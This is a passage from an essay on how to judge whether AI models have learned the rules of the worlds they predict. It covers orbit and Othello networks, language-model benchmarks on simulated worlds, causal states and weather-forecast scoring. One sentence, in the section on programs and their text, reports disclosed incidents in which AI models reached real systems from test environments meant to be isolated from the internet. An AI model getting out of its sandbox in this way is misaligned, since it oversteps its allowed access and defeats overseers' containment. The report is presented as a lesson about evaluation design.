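2. Fine-tune the network on it, which means continuing its training and letting its weights change.
3. Record the fine-tuned network's answers for inputs outside the dataset.
4. Repeat with many datasets, and check whether inputs with similar states get similar answers.

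Step 3 has no single correct answer, because many functions of the state fit a small dataset. A network whose bias matches the rules should still fit each dataset with a function of the state. As a control, the researchers gave an "oracle" the true state and the same datasets. With 100 datasets, the orbit network's answers were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in very similar states.

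They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits some numbers, to describe its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time it was run on the oracle's predictions.

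Results from the paper's other worlds suggest how a network can predict so well without the rules. Many Othello boards differ but allow the same next moves, so a network can score perfectly in training without telling them apart. Networks fine-tuned to output the board often got it wrong but got the set of legal moves right. On new tasks, the networks also tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike.

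For worlds with a finite list of states, the probe gives two scores: how often inputs in the same state get the same answer, and how often inputs in different states get different answers. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 and 0.62. One that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves gave no advantage here. In a simpler world, where an agent moves along a line of five positions, training raised the same-state score from 0.27 to 0.48. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 0.78.

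Othello networks did poorly on the 2025 test, although one trained on synthetic games had passed the 2024 test. The 2024 test measures whether a trained network continues two openings in the same way when they lead to the same board, while the 2025 test measures whether it uses what it learned about the board on a new task.

### Did the test erase what it was looking for?

Fine-tuning changes the network under test. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with probes that leave the network frozen. They tried to recover the force on 50 sets of orbits that were outside the range of the original training data.

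| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Nonlinear probe on the frozen network | 0.88 | 23% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

A frozen probe and full fine-tuning gave very different results. The paper attributes the difference to the fine-tuning data. The original training had covered stars of many masses, but every star in the fine-tuning data had a mass of exactly 1. After fine-tuning, the neurons that had changed most tracked the planet's speed and distance less well than before, but tracked mass just as well. On this account, the network lost information about distance during the test that it needed to compute the force.

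Fine-tuning can also err in the other direction. Internò and colleagues trained networks on simulated supernova explosions, but the networks predicted them badly. A linear probe on the frozen networks also failed to recover the gas's internal energy, with an average error of 140 per cent. After full fine-tuning the error was only 18 per cent, because the networks had learned the energy task during the test.

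This is a serious objection to treating the fine-tuned network as a record of what the original had learned, but it doesn't establish that the original had learned Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for at most about 83 per cent of the variance, and the probe was off by a quarter on average. Symbolic regression on the probe's output found a 1/r² term added to a leftover expression in r and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies the masses by 1/r². It is also fairly easy to do better than raw coordinates, because the force is a nonlinear function of position. A linear probe on the coordinates is bound to do poorly, and any network that transforms them nonlinearly might improve its results.

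Both results can be true of one network. The frozen probe shows that someone who already knows about force can read an approximate value from the activations. The fine-tuning test shows that the network did not rely on that value when it had to learn something new from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues want to know how a network behaves as people adapt it, so a law that vanishes during adaptation is of little use to them. The frozen probe is better for finding out what the network learned from training on orbits. Editing the activations, as in the Othello experiments, would reveal more about how the network makes its predictions. If it uses the force, doubling the value in its activations should bend the predicted orbit towards the star.

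### Kepler-like and Newton-like networks

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more basic fault in the original orbit network. The 2025 study had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word instead of giving the network coordinates as numbers, so before training, neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones. In the published network, the best linear readout of a bin's position from its internal code had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map of space could not recover the force, because force depends on distance.

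They therefore trained transformers on plain numerical coordinates of one planet orbiting a fixed sun. Small errors now built up until planets fell into the sun or flew away, but adding noise to the past positions during training largely prevented this. The networks became Newtonian only after the researchers also limited how much of the past the networks received as input.

The reason lies in what each set of rules requires. By Newton's laws, the next position follows approximately from the last two:

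r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² a, with a = −GM r(t) / |r(t)|³.

Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun, a its acceleration, M the sun's mass and Δt the time between observations. Earlier positions add nothing. Kepler's approach needs more of the past. With the sun at the origin, every point (x, y) on an orbit satisfies

√(x² + y²) = p − e₁x − e₂y,

where p, e₁ and e₂ are constants that fix the size, shape and direction of the ellipse. Three positions determine them, and further positions help to average out noise.

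With a context of two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, but the properties of the ellipse with an R² of only about 0.9. With a context of 100 positions, the pattern reversed, with an R² of about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. By this standard, the force reading from the frozen orbit network would count as partial, because its correlation of 0.91 means an R² of at most about 0.83.

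The Kepler-like networks also predicted better. Fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating from two points, so the prediction error fell as the context grew. Choosing the network that predicts best would therefore mean choosing one that represents the force less precisely, even though Newton's equation generated the data.

Both kinds of network are right about these orbits, because a planet orbiting a single fixed sun moves in an ellipse under Newton's law. The training data therefore can't separate the two rules, much as the curve for the deer herd could not separate births from deaths. A second heavy body would separate them by pulling the planet off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newton-like network would cope better with situations unlike its training data. Their evidence about what is inside the networks also comes from probes. Because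 the sun's mass is the same in every orbit, the "force" that the probe finds depends only on the planet's position, so these data can't show whether the network has the part of Newton's law that concerns mass.

### Language models against a running engine

In the experiments described so far, apart from the probes' fine-tuning, each network learned from the world it was tested on. Two benchmarks from 2026 instead give general-purpose language models a written description of an unfamiliar world and compare the models' predictions with what the world's program does.

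*WORLD AGENT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six worlds with fixed rules and no randomness. A model has to list every recorded value that will change over some period, along with its new value. Suppose ten values change and the model lists eight changes, six of them exactly right. Its precision is 6/8 and its recall is 6/10, which the benchmark combines into an F1 score of 0.67.

When the models could read explicit rules, five of the eight scored between 0.56 and 0.72 on predicting the world without feedback. When they had only qualitative descriptions, all eight scored between 0.03 and 0.15. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models depend on rule text and have not mastered the worlds' dynamics. That seems a little harsh, because no one could work out exact values from a description that omits them. The models were better at predicting which rules would take effect, scoring 0.28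 to 0.50 even without the explicit rules.

In a fairer condition with feedback, the model controls one character and sees what actually happened after each prediction, so it can infer missing details. Without the explicit rules, scores then ranged from 0.16 to 0.53. Scores for predictions 48 time units ahead stayed at around 0.15 on average, and no model reached 0.25, so feedback helped the models follow the world as it changed more than it helped them predict it far ahead.

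In another part of the benchmark, models have to keep a world running as a story unfolds. For example, a courier may have to hand a guard a card before the guard can open a gate, but a model might end with the gate open even though the courier never handed over the card. The models carried out 69 to 81 per cent of the required items, but satisfied only 51 to 74 per cent of the required relations of cause, order and timing. These scores are less secure than those for the predictions, because a language model first judges which events took place, and programs then check the relations among them.

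*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations expand, trade and fight. Each of its 475 worlds contains three to ten computer-controlled civilizations. Language models read reports on the game and answer three kinds of question: how quantities such as military strength will develop, what hidden traits and world settings shaped the events, and what would change if someone edited the game, such as by adding money to a treasury.

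For the last kind, the researchers load a saved game and run it with and without the edit. They score the predicted size of the effects by

capture = 1 − (sum of |predicted effect − actual effect|) / (sum of |actual effect|).

If an edit raises a quantity by 10 and a model predicts a rise of 25, the model's capture is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. A model that predicted no effect would get 0. In the table, 0 is also the score for extending trends (first column) and for guessing (traits, settings and direction).

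| System | Forecasts of quantities | Hidden traits | Hidden settings | Direction of effects | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

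GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities but did no better than chance at ranking civilizations by their traits. Every model had a negative capture score in these worlds, although most predicted the direction of effects better than chance. They generally overreacted, and they shifted their forecasts about as much for placebo edits, which should change little or nothing, as for real ones. Randomness in the game lowers the highest achievable score to 0.39, but it cannot explain the negative scores, because a model that predicts no effect would still score 0.

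Models could also forecast well after predicting the intermediate steps badly. When they had to predict intermediate states before answering, between 4.7 and 9.5 per cent of their answers beat the reference forecast although their intermediate predictions did not. In a small study, four models advised an agent playing the game. Compared with letting the agent review its own plans, advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised its score by 1.40 and 1.28 points. Advice from Kimi K3, which forecast better than either, lowered it by 0.66.

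In the standard version of Freeciv, several of the personality traits stored for each civilization had little or no effect on how it played. The researchers changed the program so that these traits affected play before asking the models to infer the hidden traits. Without that change, they could still have scored the models' answers against the stored values, but the values for those traits would have corresponded to almost nothing in the game.

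## Is the generator of a synthetic world reality or another model?

The best counterexample to the objection relies on a difference between a floor plan and an Othello program. A floor plan only describes the office and may be wrong, and redrawing it doesn't move the walls. The Othello program produces every move that the network ever sees, and editing its rules changes which moves are legal. In the triangle inequality for the robot's map, the troublesome quantity was d(R,W), the distance between the reference model and the world. When the reference model is the generator, that distance seems to be zero, so a network's error against R is its error against W.

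### A coin with a hidden switch

Different generators can produce the same process. A program that prints 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step, whatever it printed before, needs only one state. A second program flips a switch between two positions after every symbol, but prints 0 or 1 with equal probability in both positions. The sequences from the two programs are statistically identical, and a network that gives each symbol a probability of one half predicts both as well as anyone could from the output. An evaluator who required the network's states to match the generator's would pass the network on the first program and fail it on the second.

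Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation*, offer a measure of such surplus detail. They define the "gauge information" of a set of states as

φ = H(state | the entire past and future of the output),

which is the uncertainty about the state that remains after someone has seen every symbol. For the program with the switch, φ is 1 bit, because even a complete record of the output leaves both positions equally likely. For the one-state program it is 0.

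The evaluator can avoid the problem by comparing the network with the smallest model that predicts as well as possible. This model treats past sequences as the same state if they lead to the same predictions. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) calls these states the causal states of the process, and the model its ε-machine. The coin has one causal state, whichever program printed the sequence.

Some hidden states do matter for prediction. In the Even Process, one of Crutchfield and colleagues' examples, 1s come only in runs of even length. The generator tosses a coin in state A. On heads it prints 0 and stays in A, and on tails it prints 1 and moves to B, where it prints another 1 and returns to A. An observer who has seen a 0 followed by three 1s knows that the next symbol is 1. A network that does not distinguish A from B will fail to predict this, so it is fair to require both states.

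However, the smallest predictor need not be the smallest generator. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) notes that a smaller machine can sometimes produce the same statistics without being predictive, and that the resulting process typically has infinitely many causal states. This is why a generator with three hidden states could give an ideal observer a fractal set of beliefs.

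"The states of the generator" is not a well-defined standard until someone specifies which description of the generator they mean. But all these descriptions give every sequence of symbols the same probability, so a network's probabilities are right or wrong whichever description is used. The descriptions differ only about what someone would find by inspecting the program. If the target is the whole computer and not just its output, the network has missed part of it.

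### Quantum descriptions of ordinary sequences

For some processes, the descriptions differ in kind as well as size. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and three older types of network to predict the next symbol in three processes. One was the process with three hidden states and a fractal of beliefs. Another, the Bloch Walk, cannot be generated with a finite number of classical states, but a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate it. The third, the Moon process, has no finite classical or quantum generator, but a simple rule for updating a three-dimensional vector reproduces it. "Quantum" here describes the mathematics of the smallest description, not the hardware. An ordinary computer can handle all three processes, because tracking a qubit takes only a few real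 numbers.

The researchers fitted a linear map from the networks' activations to an ideal observer's beliefs, as Shai and colleagues had done in 2024. They then checked whether sequences with similar ideal beliefs also had similar mapped activations. For transformers and LSTMs, R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 on all three processes. Networks with random weights fitted the beliefs badly. When the researchers instead used the beliefs of a classical approximation that uses only the last three symbols, R² was 0.42 to 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process.

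That last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the approximation also did poorly on the process that does have a finite classical generator, where R² was between 0.5 and 0.88. The low scores may only show that three symbols are too few. The good fit to the ideal beliefs is more informative, and suggests that the networks track what the past implies about the future. But it can't identify the mechanism that produced the sequences, since any exact generator would have led to the same beliefs about the future.

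*An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality* defines the "true world" by a rule, Pr⋆, that specifies only the probabilities of outcomes, given the history and the next action. The definition leaves out the mechanism that produces those outcomes, so the one-state coin and the coin with the switch are the same true world.

The paper's main example is a clock that draws a hidden lifetime L at every reset. If left alone, it ticks L times and then breaks. At each step an agent can wait, pay to reset the clock, or bet on another tick. The chance of another tick rises and falls with the clock's age and never settles into a repeating cycle. But during an endless run of ticks, the predictions of any model with finitely many classical memory states eventually repeat. The paper proves that every such model either assigns arbitrarily close values to actions at times when one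 is clearly better, or recommends the worse action at least half the time. A model with a single qutrit, a quantum memory with three basis states, is exact.

However, long runs are extremely rare. With the paper's illustrative settings, fewer than two clocks in 100 million would reach 20 ticks, and a larger classical memory postpones the failure. The paper gives every step of the run equal weight because rare situations can be critical for safety. That concern is reasonable, but equal weighting makes the result more a limit on perfect models than a practical problem for good ones.

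The clock example also shows that the definition leaves out how a program produces its behavior. One programmer could write a clock that draws L = 7 at the reset and stores the number. Another could write one that breaks at each step with the right probability for its age. No sequence of waits, resets and bets can tell these programs apart. But changing the stored 7 to a 3 makes the first clock break earlier, and the second has no such number to change. The definition suits an agent with only those three actions, but someone who can edit the program's memory can discover facts about it that Pr⋆ does not include.

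### Recovering hidden causes

Causal representation learning is the study of when a learner can recover hidden variables from observations such as images. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains that exact recovery is generally impossible without assumptions, so researchers prove recovery only up to certain ambiguities.

Suppose a simulator draws pictures of an office from the outdoor temperature V₁ and the indoor temperature V₂ = V₁ + U, where U is the warming from the heating and does not depend on V₁. A learner could describe the same pictures with V₁ and U, neither of which affects the other. Since either pair determines every picture, no number of pictures made without an intervention will show whether the hidden variables affect each other. An intervention can help. If someone sets the indoor temperature without regard to the weather, the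 description with V₁ and V₂ needs only one change, but in the description with V₁ and U, the heating must now depend on the weather in exactly the way that cancels the weather's effect on the indoor temperature.

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, prove how much a learner can recover from such data. Their theorem for any number of variables assumes that:

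1. the learner knows how many hidden variables there are, and no variable causes itself through a loop;
2. variables are statistically independent only where the causal graph implies it;
3. the observations are a smooth, reversible function of the hidden variables, and the function is the same in every dataset;
4. the datasets differ only through interventions, each of which cuts a single variable off from its causes;
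5. each variable has a pair of datasets with two different interventions on it, and the learner knows which datasets form a pair but not which variable they concern;
6. the probability distributions are smooth and cover all values, and the ratio between a variable's two intervention distributions always rises or always falls.

Any solution that fits all the datasets and meets the same assumptions then has the right causal graph, apart from the names of the variables. Each true variable is related to one learned variable by

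Vᵢ = ψᵢ(Z_π(i)),

where π relabels the variables and ψᵢ is a smooth, reversible change of scale. In the office, the learner might recover the indoor temperature on a stretched scale, without knowing that it was the indoor temperature. von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that interventional data alone cannot remove these ambiguities, because for every relabelled or rescaled solution there are equally simple interventions that produce the same observations.

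These ambiguities are fairly harmless. The learner can't predict what happens when the outdoor temperature rises by five degrees, because its data don't determine the size of a degree. But every solution gives the same strength for one variable's influence on another, as measured by an information-theoretic quantity. The researchers also simulated worlds with two hidden variables. In most of them, the model with the right graph and intervention targets fitted new data better than models that had either wrong.

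Weaker interventions leave more serious ambiguities. If an intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them, the best possible result without further assumptions is recovery "up to ancestors", according to *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024). A learned variable may then mix the true one with its direct and indirect causes.

In the simulator, V₂ can be a number in memory that the program uses to draw the picture, so the learned Z has something to match. This answers a critic who could object that the theorem compares Z only with V, which is another model. The theorem's assumptions are a bigger problem. The simulator's designer can make sure that they hold, but someone with photographs of a real office doesn't know how many hidden variables there are, and opening a window may change several of them at once.

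### The program and its text

Code describes what a computer will do but produces nothing by itself, and the description can mislead. A programmer who asks for 0 or 1 with equal probability usually gets a pseudorandom generator, which uses fixed arithmetic to turn a starting number into a sequence that looks random. Anyone who knows the arithmetic and the starting number can predict every symbol, so the program isn't strictly tossing a fair coin. The inert personality traits in Freeciv could mislead a reader of the code in a similar way.

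Designers can also be wrong about where their synthetic world ends. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) both disclose that AI models reached real systems from test environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet.

The computer's behavior is a physical event, just as a door opening is, so the running program is W, and its source code and manual are versions of R. The distance d(R,W) is the gap between what the designers think they built and what they actually built, so it is not zero by definition. Researchers can avoid relying on the code's text by running the program, as the Freeciv researchers did when they replayed saved games with and without an edit.

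In the household game ALFWorld, the judge treated the program's next text as "ground truth". That text is part of W if the target is what the game will print. If the target is instead the household state stored in the program, the text is a report about that state, and a bug could make it false.

For synthetic worlds, this is enough to defeat the truth claim. Suppose a thousand networks learn from drivers who never turn straight back, and all of them conclude that U-turns are illegal. The program still accepts U-turns. Editing the code and running it changes which turns the program accepts, while editing the networks does not. The code's special status comes from this causal role rather than from agreement with other models, which answers the objection that the networks merely disagree with one more model. Anyone who wants to keep the truth claim for the natural world has to explain why accuracy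 should be something different there just because nobody wrote the rules.

The definition claim is harder to defeat this way. A criterion such as "the model's probabilities equal Pr⋆" has mathematical objects on both sides. It applies to a computer only once someone has specified which voltages count as a 0 and which memory cells stand for a square of the board. Engineers made these choices and built the hardware to respect them, so there is much less room for doubt than with an old floor plan. But the formula doesn't include its connection to the computer, so the researcher has to assert that connection, as the engineer asserted her plan.

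The checking claim also holds here, but it gives little cause for worry. A researcher learns what the program did by reading a log, and logs can be faulty. But she can rerun the program from the same starting number, record different variables, or ask a colleague to run it on another machine.

### From synthetic worlds to natural ones

Most people who study these worlds want to learn about AI systems whose surroundings nobody programmed. A network can be accurate about a simulator but wrong about what the simulator represents. For example, it could match a Newtonian simulation of the planets perfectly and still be slightly wrong about Mercury, because Newton's law does not quite fit Mercury's orbit.

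Confidence in a method can carry over from a known setting to an unknown one. An engineer who wants to use a laser scanner in an unmeasured building can first test it in a room where she knows the distances. If its errors there are below 1 cm, she can expect similar errors elsewhere, as long as the new rooms don't differ in ways that affect the laser, such as having glass partitions.

Suppose a test passes 95 per cent of networks known to have learned their generator's rules and 10 per cent of those known not to have. If half of the natural systems that an evaluator examines have learned the corresponding regularities, a system that passes has about a 90 per cent chance of having learned them. If only one in ten has, the chance is about 51 per cent. Both calculations assume that the test makes errors as often in the natural setting as in the synthetic one, which experiments in synthetic worlds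 alone cannot show.

Failures carry over to other networks more easily than successes do. Flexible alignment maps "found" an algorithm in networks with random weights, which gives evaluators a reason to distrust such maps on any network until someone explains why the same thing would not happen there.

Riechers and colleagues expect that many trained models, including the most advanced ones, already use the kind of compact representation they found. They base this on the close agreement between different types of network, but did not test it on large language models. The agreement is evidence that the choice of network matters little, but weaker evidence that the result extends from a process with a minimal description in a few dimensions to ordinary English. To fit their map, they also had to calculate the correct belief after each sequence. Nobody knows how to do that for English, so an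 evaluator can't simply repeat their test on a language model.

Natural data also tend to cover less than synthetic data. Someone who writes a synthetic world can generate data from every action its rules allow, while natural data record only what people and instruments happened to do. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a model learned from natural data may cover only those interactions. An evaluator can imitate this limitation by leaving some legal actions out of a synthetic world's training data and checking whether her test detects the gap.

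She can also make the natural case more like the synthetic one. For example, she might move a partition in a real office by 40 cm and check whether it moves by the same amount on the robot's map. She would then rely on a tape measure for the right answer, with whatever error it has.

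## AI systems scored against measurements and reference answers

Researchers can score weather models against several references, and some have published how far those references differ from one another. They can't change a past storm's path to see whether a forecasting system would have predicted the new one, as an engineer can move a partition to see whether it moves on a robot's map. They also didn't write the rules that weather follows, and most of the atmosphere has no instruments in it.

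### A weather record made with a model

Traditional forecasters solve the equations of physics on a supercomputer, starting from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. AI forecasters instead learn from past weather, which requires a complete record at regular intervals that instruments alone don't provide. Most of them train on ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025) describes how a reanalysis combines past observations with a physics model's predictions, which ERA5 does over twelve-hour windows. ERA5 covers every hour since 1940 on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart.

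In a simplified case, suppose the physics model predicts 10 °C for a grid cell, with a typical error of 1 degree. A thermometer in the cell reads 12 °C, with a typical error of 2 degrees, partly because one garden may be warmer than the cell as a whole. Weighting each value by the inverse of its squared error gives

(1 × 10 + ¼ × 12) / (1 + ¼) = 10.4 °C.

The real procedure adjusts millions of values together, and the physics spreads the effect of each observation to places without instruments. ERA5 is therefore a data model, like the curve for the deer, except that a physics model fills in much of the missing data. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) notes that people often call such data "ground truth", although they "only approximate the true state of the atmosphere".

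An AI forecaster typically learns to predict ERA5's values at one moment from its values at an earlier one, and is then scored against years of ERA5 that it did not train on. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, call this practice circular, but it is only partly so, because the test years contain observations that had no influence on the training data. Still, if ERA5 always underestimates the wind in a certain fjord, a system scores better by repeating that error.

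*Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* recommends scoring each system on the dataset it trained on, and other researchers explain that this avoids penalising a system for systematic differences between datasets. This is fair when comparing learning methods, but a farmer wants to know the actual temperature in her field rather than the value in a dataset.

### Scores against instruments

Gupta and colleagues scored seven AI forecasters over India in 2022 against both ERA5 and 458 weather stations. Average errors in temperature and wind were 15 to 45 per cent larger against the stations than against ERA5, and for forecasts 15 days ahead the two scores differed by a factor of about two. Most systems came closest to ERA5. Aurora, which was trained on sixteen sets of model output, came closest to the forecasts of HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics model.

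For rain, the instruments are less clearly the better reference. The AI models forecast slightly more monsoon rain than India's gauges recorded. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the gauges recorded too little, because they are too sparse and lose water to splashing and wind. Those faults should not affect ERA5, which uses satellites and no rainfall measurements from India. But the AI models were trained on ERA5, so their agreement with it is poor evidence against the gauges. Comparing an ordinary gauge with a better-shielded one beside it would give better evidence.

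### Adding up the errors

A realist can use the references to connect a model's output to measurements. Suppose a forecast differs from the reanalysis by 1.0 degree and the reanalysis differs from thermometer readings by 0.5 degrees. Both figures are root-mean-square differences (the square root of the average squared difference) over the same places and times. The triangle inequality holds for them as it did for the floor plan, so the forecast differs from the thermometer readings by between 0.5 and 1.5 degrees.

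The upper limit applies if, say, the reanalysis is 0.5 degrees too warm everywhere and the forecast is another degree warmer. The lower limit applies if the forecast is a degree cooler than the reanalysis. In general, with M for the forecast, R for the reanalysis and T for the thermometers,

d(M,T)² = d(M,R)² + d(R,T)² + 2 × average of (M − R)(R − T).

If the two sets of differences are unrelated, the last term is zero and the total is √(1.0² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. The term is negative when the forecast tends to be on the same side of the reanalysis as the thermometer readings.

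The chain of references can continue. If the thermometers are within 0.2 degrees of the actual air temperature, the forecast's error is between 0.3 and 1.7 degrees. More links widen the range, but only up to a limit if each new error is much smaller than the last. For example, errors of 0.5, 0.05, 0.005 and so on never add up to more than 0.56. So a regress of references would not by itself make accuracy unknowable. The objector can still ask where each error figure came from, and the calculation covers only places that have thermometers.

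*A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a real chain. Wind forecasts for 2016 to 2022, made up to three days ahead, were scored against both ERA5 and measurements from twelve stations among mountains and fjords. GraphCast and FourCastNet 3 are AI systems trained on ERA5. The last two columns are calculated from ERA5's own error at the stations, which was 2.71 metres per second.

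| Forecast | Error against ERA5 (m/s) | Error against stations (m/s) | Range that the triangle inequality allows | Expected if the differences are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 1.14 | 2.94 | 1.57–3.85 | 2.94 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 1.24 | 2.96 | 1.47–3.95 | 2.98 |
| HRES | 1.31 | 2.89 | 1.40–4.02 | 3.01 |

Every error more than doubles when the reference changes, and HRES goes from last place to first. HRES also does better against the stations than expected from the last column, so some of its departures from ERA5 were probably in the right direction, even though they counted as errors in the score against ERA5. This calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over stations.

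The new ranking is also uncertain. The three systems' errors are within 0.07 metres per second of each other, and when Chen and colleagues allowed for the small number of stations, only the gap between HRES and FourCastNet 3 was statistically significant. FourCastNet 3 had the smallest error in strong winds, although all three systems predicted far too little wind. The main findings are that the systems perform about equally well at the stations and that GraphCast's lead when scored against ERA5 did not carry over to them.

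A station measures the wind at one mast, while ERA5 estimates something closer to an average over a large area of mountain and water, so some of its error of 2.71 may not be error in estimating that average. CARRA1, a regional reanalysis with grid points about 2.5 km apart, had an error of 2.41 at the same stations. A pilot who wants the wind at the runway and a climate scientist who wants the regional average could reasonably give the same forecast different scores.

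### Which heat records happened

The choice of reference also affects which extreme events researchers identify. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of record heat on land in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded ERA5's maximum for that place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017. They looked for records in two references, ERA5 and the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts its forecasts. ERA5 contained 622,799 records and the HRES estimate 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both.

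The forecasts were ensembles, sets of slightly different predictions whose spread gives a probability. Researchers can score these probabilities with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 30 per cent chance of a record scores 0.49 if the record occurs and 0.09 if it doesn't.

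Two AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, had Brier scores 24 and 21 per cent better than the physics ensemble's for records three days ahead when scored against the HRES estimate. When scored against ERA5, both did worse than the physics ensemble at three days ahead but better at three and a half. Much of the difference between the two sets of results came from records that were only in the HRES estimate. The AI systems had given these high probabilities, which counted as hits against the HRES estimate and false alarms against ERA5. In a test on 2020, GenCast, an earlier AI system trained only on ERA5, beat the physics ensemble against ERA5 but came last against the HRES estimate.

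Predictions of heat records can also be checked against station measurements, rather than only against ERA5 or the HRES estimate. Wessel and colleagues used measurements from 5,778 stations, on which neither of the newer AI systems had directly trained. Against these measurements, WeatherNext 2 was 10 per cent better than the physics ensemble three days ahead, and WeatherGen was 7 per cent better. The stations are not a fully independent reference, because both ERA5 and the HRES estimate use their data, but they helped to resolve a disagreement between those two.

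The station measurements also showed that the HRES estimate had made the AI systems look better than they were. Against that estimate, between 9 and 21 per cent of records were hotter than every prediction in an AI ensemble, depending on the system and how far ahead it forecast. Against the station measurements, 50 to 52 per cent were. The physics ensemble missed 62 to 63 per cent of the station records, so the ranking changed much less than the scores did.

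A score must also suit what a forecast is meant to represent. If tomorrow will be either 30 or 40 °C with equal probability, the single number with the lowest expected squared error is 35, a temperature that will not occur. Wessel and colleagues argue that this is why AI systems trained to minimise this error seem poor at predicting record-breaking weather when compared with HRES, which simulates one physically possible course of the weather. More accurate measurements would not remove this difference between the two kinds of forecast.

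### Where the chain ends

If the stations can settle a dispute between two datasets, it matters whether their readings are also just model output. Many weather stations measure temperature with a platinum wire whose electrical resistance rises as it warms. That resistance is the instrument's final state, which philosophers of measurement call an "indication". *Calibration* (Tal 2017) describes calibration as establishing a reliable relation between such indications and features of the measured objects.

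Suppose the wire has a resistance of 100.0 ohms in melting ice, 138.5 ohms in boiling water at standard pressure, and 119.4 ohms in a warm bath. A technician who draws a straight line between the two known points will report that the bath is at 50.4 °C. If she uses the standard formula for platinum, which gives a slight curve, she will report 50.0 °C. She gets different temperatures from the same resistance, so the temperature she reports depends partly on a model of platinum.

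Tal's *The Epistemology of Measurement* concludes that people can judge claims about accuracy and error only relative to "a choice of idealized modelling assumptions". For example, if two thermometers in separate baths disagree by 0.3 degrees, one thermometer may be faulty, or the baths may differ in temperature. A technician can swap the thermometers and see whether the difference moves with them, but she has to assume that the baths stayed the same and that both instruments respond to temperature.

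The chain ends at a measurement standard. The official vocabulary of metrology, quoted in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine, defines a standard as a "realization of the definition of a given quantity", with a stated value and uncertainty, that people use as a reference. One standard for temperature is a sealed cell of very pure water in which ice, liquid and vapour coexist. The temperature scale that laboratories use assigns this cell 0.01 °C.

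By this definition, a standard is a physical thing together with a description of it. The number 0.01 is a convention, and the stated uncertainty depends on a model of, for instance, how much impurities lower the freezing point. Tal seems right that without such a description nobody could use the cell as a reference. But a technician calibrates a thermometer by putting it in the cell, where the water changes the thermometer's resistance. If the cell had warmed to 5 °C, the resistance would have been different whatever was written on the certificate.

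The end of the chain is therefore not simply a model, but what people can conclude from it depends on one. The figure of 0.2 degrees for the thermometers holds only if the assumptions behind it are true. For example, sunlight might warm a thermometer's housing by a whole degree on calm days. A technician can test for this by shading the housing and watching the reading, but she needs some idea of how sunlight heats things to think of that test.

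### Referents in engineering

Some engineers have made the objection part of their method. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (Taylor, Louis and Mocko, 2025) proposes seven axioms for judging how well a simulation matches a physical system such as a ground vehicle. Under the third axiom, engineers can't compare a model directly with the real world, only with a "referent", the best available knowledge of the system, which may be test results or a better model. The paper's reason is that infinitely many phenomena could affect a physical system, so any analysis has to begin with a finite set of information.

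This accepts the checking claim and comes close to the definition claim, but does not accept the truth claim. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that fidelity is supposed to mean similarity to reality, so they call it necessary to know how far the referent differs from reality. They don't explain how to find this out, and by their own axiom it would take another referent. An engineer could realistically expect this to yield the sum of errors from the weather example.

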